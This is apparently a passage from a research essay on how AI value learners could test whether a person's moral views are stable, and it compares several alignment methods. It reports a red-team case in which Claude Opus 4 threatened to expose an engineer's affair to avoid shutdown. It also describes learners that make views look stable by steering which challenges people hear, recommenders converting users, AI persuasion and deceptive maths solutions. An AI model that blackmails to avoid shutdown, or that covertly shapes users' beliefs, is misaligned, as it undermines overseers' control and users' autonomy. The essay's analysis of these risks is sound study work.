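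The data also don't show that challenges had no effect. They are compatible with an effect of 13 points, which would mean that challenges doubled the rate of revision. A learner would therefore be wrong to conclude from these data that the views are stable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 18% and 12%, it would need about 550 judgments in each group.

Even this assumes the judgments are independent. If the 200 in each group came from twenty people who gave ten each, and some people change their minds more readily than others, the data contain less information. With a correlation of just 0.1 between judgments by the same person, the interval widens to between −4 and 16 points.

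### How a learner can produce the stability it reports

Both calculations assume that the learner only observes. But a learner that talks to Nadia also influences what she thinks about, and it can make her view look stable by choosing which challenges she hears. It might give her sixty objections she has already answered, or sixty weak ones. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the developers train the system on clients' satisfaction, and clients dislike having their views attacked, the system may learn to avoid the arguments most likely to unsettle them. The 5% bound would still be correct for the kind of challenges the system chose, but it wouldn't cover the arguments the system avoided.

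The system can also change the person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom a recommender system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob does not want this and at first rates exposure at −100. But exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each made from his point of view at the time, and acts at least three times, the highest-scoring strategy is to convert him immediately and keep him converted.

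One might instead score everything by Bob's original values. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first meets him, that objective rewards the system for keeping him one, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". In either case, an observer who questioned Bob every month would get the same answers and find that he had no wish to change. Carroll and colleagues add that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look beneficial, as it might if the system had taught him to enjoy exercise, so we can't tell from the numbers whether Bob changed for a good reason.

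Even neutral questions can change a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that asking people for their preferences already intervenes in how those preferences form. They cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak. Piotr had hardly any view about inheritance before the solicitors' system asked him to divide twenty estates, and he may have formed one by the end.

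Two studies published in 2026 give a clearer picture of how much a system can influence people when it tries to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a typed conversation lasting about 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI systems moved people's ratings about 14 points towards the position they argued for. Human debaters moved them about 8 points, although all had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system.

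Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that persuasion had a much smaller effect when it was hidden. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation shifted it by 21.

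This is reassuring about chatbots that drop hints, at least if the subject comes up only now and then, but less so about value learners. To test whether Nadia's view survives a challenge, a learner has to raise the subject and argue with her, and that is the kind of conversation that changed people's views most.

The timing of measurement also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later, and the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A learner that tests someone on the same day it persuades her may report a new conviction that mostly fades within months.

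*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI system reduced people's confidence in their opinions for up to 21 days, but found no sign that the system could strengthen opinions when instructed to. If this holds generally, a value learner is more likely to produce false stability by sparing people difficult arguments, or by moving them to a new view and then leaving them alone, than by reinforcing the views they already hold.

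### Which safeguards would help

Telling an AI system not to persuade, or warning people that it might, does not seem to be enough to prevent it from changing their beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Belief still fell by 11.6 points when the system supplied facts and counterarguments without aiming to persuade, and by 9.1 points when researchers told participants that it would try to persuade them. Neither drop was detectably smaller than with the standard version. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) likewise found that spoken conversations with a language model shifted opinions even without instructions to persuade. Teaching people about AI beforehand may work better, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a protective effect.

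It would help more if the learner did not choose the challenges. Supporters of each rival view could write them, and a random draw that the learner cannot alter could decide which ones Nadia gets. The log should show every challenge she received and any that the system skipped. A separate system or a person should record her responses, and the developers should not reward either system for finding stability or for pleasing her.

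The length and speed of the arguments also need limits. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI systems to human levels of both, the systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. The systems' effect was still nearly 10 points, so limits only reduce the problem. Someone other than Nadia also has to check the facts before she hears the arguments, because participants in the study were almost entirely unable to notice when a persuader made things up, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

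The most informative safeguard may be to take a group of clients with similar views and have the system argue for equal shares with a random half and for division by need with the rest. If most clients end up agreeing with whatever the system argued, their final views are better evidence about the system than about them. The researchers should question the clients again after several months without contact, and compare them with clients who had talked to the system only about something else.

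### Wording the narrow and the wide claim

Suppose the solicitors' system did all this with Nadia. A report on the narrow version, which covers her judgments and the principle that fits them, could say:

> Nadia judged forty inheritance cases before stating any principle. Her rule of equal shares accounts for all but two of those judgments. She dropped each of the two for a reason that does not depend on the rule, and six months later she had not gone back to either. Four people who began with similar judgments but saw the cases in different orders reached the same rule. An independent panel then compiled a pool of further cases. We drew sixty of them at random, and none led her to a lasting revision, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the cases in the pool would. We did not test her rule against rival principles.

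The wide claim needs different challenges, and it should name them:

> Nadia has also considered division by need, extra shares for carers and the abolition of inheritance, along with two accounts of what parents owe their children. Supporters of each position wrote the case for it and agreed that she could explain it fairly. We drew sixty arguments at random from their pool, and none led her to a lasting revision. She held the same view six months after her last conversation with the system. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 5% of the arguments in that pool would change her view. She has not considered arguments about free will, or any position outside the pool.

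For Piotr, the system could report only that he gave the same answers on several days and that nobody had yet challenged them. For Sven, it would have to report that he dropped his judgment about carers because it conflicted with his rule, and that the judgment came back when he heard about his friend.

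## How existing methods compare with that standard

No existing proposal for working out what people value would collect all the information used in the report on Nadia. Some try to predict what a person would think after reflection, and others ask the person to reflect. A third group adjusts a language model, without consulting the person, until its answers fit a set of written principles or one another.

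### Predicting where reflection would lead

The earliest of these proposals, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), would spare Nadia the weeks of questioning. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but he would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, that his stated reason is a rationalisation, and that he believes hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

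The AI would start from a complete readout of Fred's brain, or an approximate model of his mind, and would revise the model while leaving Fred alone. This has advantages over conversation because the AI could not talk Fred into a view by questioning him, and it could restart the model from the same point and present the arguments in any order. If the method worked, it would directly address whether Fred's views survive new challenges. But all its evidence would be predictions, which someone would have to check.

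How far anyone could check a prediction about a person's wishes depends on what Yudkowsky calls its distance. A prediction is at a short distance if Fred would readily agree once someone explained it to him, at a medium distance if he would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance if his present self would find the predicted wish incomprehensible. The solicitors could test a short-distance prediction about Nadia by explaining it to her. They could test some medium-distance predictions if she had the time, though teaching her would also influence her. At a long distance, nothing she could say now would distinguish a correct prediction from a mistaken one.

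Yudkowsky also wants the AI to track how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are and how far they contradict one another. If there is too much of either, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down. Where the wishes are clear, it looks for agreement between people, which is what "coherent" means in the proposal's name. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. That is sensible when stability is in doubt, since an AI unsure whether Nadia's view would last has more reason to warn her than to rewrite her will. Later in the essay, however, Yudkowsky demotes these rules because they could make a flawed first design too hard to replace.

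The first design matters a great deal because its first task is to work out what method of extrapolation people would want, and it may then replace itself. Yudkowsky allows that different first designs might lead to essentially the same endpoint or settle into different "self-consistent attractors". In the second case the result would be route dependent, because it would depend on which first design the programmers chose.

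A similar problem arises for one person. In *Too many cooks*, Alex Horne (2022) argues that if what someone ought to do depends on what an ideal version of them would want, there are too many ideal versions to give a determinate answer. One improved version of Nadia, who has spent a year nursing a parent, might favour carers. Another, who has vividly imagined growing up poor, might favour people in need. A third, who has become calmer and more impartial, might keep equal shares.

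Someone then has to choose between these Nadias. Full information may not settle the choice, because two people can know the same facts and want different things. Nadia's present attitudes may not settle it either, since she has never considered which kinds of improvement to trust. And if the improved Nadias choose the method of improvement, each may prefer the method that produced her. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating people's wishes in the way they would want them extrapolated, which runs into the last two difficulties.

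The objection does not apply to questions on which every reasonable method of improvement gives the same answer, and there may be many of these. But someone would have to run several methods to identify them, and nobody can yet run any.

Two recent papers keep some of Yudkowsky's aims but drop the prediction. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, objects that Yudkowsky's proposal requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. The paper would instead require AI systems to be accurate, honest, competent and predictable, because almost any set of goals needs these. Beyond that, it would leave room for people's different values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Both approaches are more practical, but neither addresses whether Nadia's view is stable.

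### Asking people to reflect

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system that talks to people to learn what each of them means by a value. In the first study, 21 people watched clips of an agent picking apples among three neighbours on a simulated farm with four orchards. They had to teach the system what respectful behaviour would mean for this agent.

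The system first picked a few contrasting clips, and the person explained in one to three sentences whether the agent had been respectful in each. A language model then listed features the person seemed to be relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others, such as whether it picked up garbage. The person could adopt these suggestions and explain the first clips again. Next, the system presented the clips it had classified with the least confidence for the person to judge. The system is designed to stop once its confidence about every clip in a pool passes a threshold, but in the study each person went through at most one round of each kind.

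This stopping rule concerns the system's uncertainty, not the person's. Piotr would satisfy it quickly, because his habit makes him easy to predict.

The conversations took 16 minutes on average. Participants used 12 features in all to judge respect, but one person relied on a single feature, three relied on seven, and only one pair used the same set. Each person then labelled 50 new clips, and Blair and colleagues tested the system on 20 of them. Its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that used only what people had said before the reflective part scored 59%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas about self-driving cars, and the full system scored 65% while the pre-reflection version scored 53%.

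Blair and colleagues credit structured reflection with the improvement, but the full system also had more information about each person, which could have helped even if nobody had reflected. Another problem is that people labelled the test clips after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Suppose someone had never thought about garbage until the system mentioned it, and then labelled the clips accordingly. The full system would predict those labels better than the version without the later conversation, whether the conversation had helped them discover what they thought or had given them a new opinion.

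Kanwal and Tran argue that, in general, if alignment means satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want. Researchers could separate the two in this study by having people label the same clips before the conversation, just after it and some months later, and by varying the suggestions at random. As it stands, the study gives some evidence that people's explanations fit their verdicts on one day. It gives little evidence about revision, since only seven of the 21 people, and one of the nine, went back to reconsider their first explanations.

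*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a study in which a representative sample of 500 Americans considered other people's values as well as their own. The study used three divisive questions, one of them about advice on abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in such a situation and wrote this up as a value. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. These judgments form the links of a "moral graph", which point towards the values that participants consider wiser. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the graph fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

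A link in the graph resembles a prediction about where reflection leads, made by people instead of a machine, but people can approve of a change without making it themselves. Sven might agree that someone who shifts from thinking about equality to thinking about care has grown wiser, and still divide every estate equally. To test the link, researchers would have to follow people who hold the first value, present them with the case for the second, and see whether they adopt the second and keep it. The high ratings for fairness help show whether people will accept the result, but a process that everyone considers fair can still lead to values that its participants would abandon after a good objection.

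Later writers hope that language models can support this kind of reflection on a larger scale. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that they could support a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium, but it also warns of "alignment-induced consensus" and asks for more than agreement with an average rater. If millions of people discuss their values with systems that share the same training, the systems may cause them to agree. Their agreement would then be poor evidence of where reflection leads without the systems.

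### Training on written principles

Developers can also write down principles and train a language model to follow them. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises it using a list of principles called a constitution, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model uses the same principles to compare new pairs of answers, and further training favours the ones it chooses.

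In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) interprets this kind of training as a form of wide reflective equilibrium. The raw text a model first learns from corresponds to unfiltered moral intuitions, and the answers people select or rank correspond to considered judgments. The model's learned behaviour corresponds to principles, while the constitution and the model's knowledge of the world correspond to background theories. Repeated rounds of criticism and retraining are supposed to bring these into agreement.

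The comparison is useful, but Brophy's table gives the constitution too many roles by listing it among both the principles and the background theories. A document cannot give itself the separate support that Daniels's independence constraint requires. Brophy recognises part of the problem, noting that developers supply the constitution as an instruction, whereas background theories should have support from their own fields.

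Brophy compares red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to challenging an equilibrium. In one such test in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. The behaviour conflicted with the principle that the model should be harmless, and developers were right to keep the principle and change the model. But if they resolve every conflict this way, no case can count against a principle. Trimming would then be built into the procedure, because developers would discard any verdict that disagreed with the constitution, even when the constitution was wrong.

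Within a training run, then, cases do not revise the principles. Brophy makes the same criticism, saying that constitutions are fixed, though a model may apply them flexibly, much as a court can reinterpret a constitution without amending it. Brophy proposes letting judgments about cases revise the principles, as well as the reverse. Experts and the public would help draft the principles, and a varied group of people would judge what the model should do in particular scenarios. Ethical theories, law and psychology would provide further tests. A program would look for contradictions between the model's answers and its principles, and people would review the constitution if contradictions persisted.

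This design comes much closer to the wide method, although nobody has tried it out in full. Brophy also warns that reducing a moral theory to a score can oversimplify it, and suggests treating rival theories as separate equilibria. A score for contradictions would measure fit, but the reviewers could not tell from the score alone whether the case or the principle was at fault.

Developers do rewrite their documents outside the training run. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how Anthropic's 2026 constitution weighs rules against judgment. Rules are predictable and easy to check but can lead to bad results in situations nobody foresaw, while judgment can adapt to those situations. Relying on judgment gives the details of a case more influence over how a model acts. But a new edition of a constitution is like a changed answer on Sven's list. To know whether developers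 had revised a principle because of a case, readers would need the old wording, the case that caused trouble, and the reason for changing the wording rather than the verdict.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026) describes a technique that could make such revisions much less work. It trains a model to reason about the principles that apply in its setting, so that one model might serve many settings without further training. The paper presents this as support for rapid changes to constitutions and for reflective equilibrium, since people can read the model's reasoning and endorse or dispute its answers. The solicitors could change a rule about carers and have the model's verdicts on forty families within hours. They should write down their own verdicts first, since a well-argued answer from the model may persuade them.

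*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) accepts reflective equilibrium as an analogy for training but denies that optimisation amounts to it. Optimisation looks for the best solution to a formally specified objective, whereas reflective equilibrium revises the content of principles and judgments. The formal objective can't be the whole difference, because the 2021 model of narrow equilibrium also maximises a fixed formula. The more important difference is that the 2021 model allows both the judgments and the theory to change, while constitutional training keeps the principles fixed.

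It also matters whose judgments are in balance. Brophy says the designers do the genuine reflecting, not the model, because a model's "judgments" are outputs and its "principles" are parameter settings. If anyone reaches equilibrium, it is the developers and perhaps the people they consult. Even if a model applied equal shares without fail for years, under every kind of pressure, the solicitors would not learn from this whether Nadia would still accept equal shares after hearing the case for need.

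### Coherence among a model's own answers

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use no written principles in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They try to explain why language models can become more accurate without anyone giving them new correct answers, as happens in some experiments where copies of a model debate each other. They propose that such methods search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers that is most predictable as a whole.

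Suppose a model answers questions 1 to N with a₁ to a_N. The coherence of this set of answers is

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(a_N | a₁, …, a_N₋₁)

Each P is the probability that the original model assigns to an answer given the earlier ones. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, so it is never above zero, and a higher value means the answers fit together better. The order of the questions should not affect the sum, although for real language models this holds only approximately.

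Comparing every possible set of answers would take far too long, so Qiu and colleagues use a standard technique called Gibbs sampling. The program repeatedly picks a question at random, discards the current answer and draws a new one from the model, given its answers to all the other questions. A setting called β controls how strongly the draws favour probable answers. The program stops after a preset number of steps, whether or not the answers have settled.

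In their sauce example, there is a 30% chance that a person uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% is divided equally among four combinations, in which the burger gets mustard or something else and the fries get ketchup or something else. Mustard is therefore more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, against log₂ 0.175 ≈ −2.51 for each of the others.

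If β is 1, the procedure ends up choosing mayonnaise for both 30% of the time. If β is 10, and other combinations have a tiny chance so that the procedure can't get stuck, the share is about

0.3¹⁰ / (0.3¹⁰ + 4 × 0.175¹⁰) ≈ 98%

The same arithmetic applies to moral views. Suppose 30% of the authors in a model's training text apply one rule to two families, and the other 70% reject that rule in both cases but split evenly among four alternatives. A strong search for coherence would nearly always return the minority's rule because its supporters agree with one another, but their agreement is no reason to think the rule is better.

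Qiu and colleagues have a theoretical result and some encouraging experiments for factual questions. They prove that if one penalises incoherent answers, using the model that best approximates the source of the correct answers gives the highest guaranteed accuracy in the worst case. They stress that other methods may do better in typical cases.

In one experiment, a small language model worked on sets of 100 school mathematics problems. Over 40 rounds, its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% on average in the best setting, and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate problems. The model's developer reports 44% on the same test with different prompts, so the search may mostly have brought out an ability the model already had. That would fit the theory, in which the correct information comes from the original training. Individual runs peaked around round 20, at an average of 46%, but identifying the peak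 requires an answer key, which the solicitors don't have for inheritance.

Another experiment tested whether coherence can expose deception. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and, when instructed, convincing but wrong ones. When a very small model assessed the solutions one at a time, it assigned higher probability to the deceptive ones. But the honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than the deceptive ones did, so a score based on coherence favoured them, even though the small model could not follow the mathematics. Deception that a model learns in training might be harder to catch than deception on request.

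The third experiment is the most worrying for moral questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and four questions from people in distress, and the program redrew its answers for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. Asked how photosynthesis works, the model eventually offered "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose a set-up where the effect was especially clear, and two other set-ups showed it less consistently.

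Coherence can therefore come from removing answers that differ from the rest. The procedure replaced the plain answer about photosynthesis because it did not resemble the others, although nothing was wrong with it. In the mathematics experiment, the procedure could replace a wrong answer for the same reason. The only reason it records for replacing an answer is the answer's low probability given the others, so the score alone doesn't show whether a change corrected a mistake or removed a sound judgment.

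Qiu and colleagues also consider the worry that the search might settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They reply that the original model has absorbed so much factual knowledge that most false systems will conflict with it. They add that people have usually exposed bad ideologies, such as the defence of slavery, through conflicts with new observations and ideas. But a search over a fixed list of questions introduces no new observations or ideas. They also acknowledge that the method may settle on a coherent falsehood unless the true answers are more coherent under the original model than an average set of answers. Researchers can check this condition in mathematics, where they have known answers to compare. But a model trained only on the writings of slaveholders might fail the condition on questions about slavery, and the procedure would not reveal the failure.

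The result is best described as narrow, even though the original model contains a great deal of science, history and moral argument. The program never has to state a principle, set out a rival to it or explain why the rival fails. It looks for fit among the model's own answers to the questions on its list.

The table compares all of these methods with the seven observations a learner would need before claiming that Nadia's view was stable.

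| What the learner records | Extrapolated volition (not built) | Reflective dialogue | Moral graph | Constitutional training | Brophy's two-way revision (untested) | Coherence optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments on several days | Predicted | One session | Not repeated | Model's outputs only | People's verdicts on scenarios | Model's answers only |
| Principles the person endorses | Predicted | Features the person confirms | Values the person describes | Developer's principles | Principles from experts and the public | None stated |
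| Background beliefs | Predicted | No | No | No | Yes, for the group | Whatever the model absorbed |
| Revisions with reasons | Predicted | A few | Opinions on other people's changes | No | Reviews of the constitution | Changes without reasons |
| Discarded judgments and their return | Predicted | No | No | No | Not specified | No |
| Challenges from several sides | Simulated | System's suggestions | Other participants' values | Testers' attacks on the model | Yes | Model's other answers |
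| Results in other orders | Simulated | No | No | No | Not specified | Repeated runs of the model |
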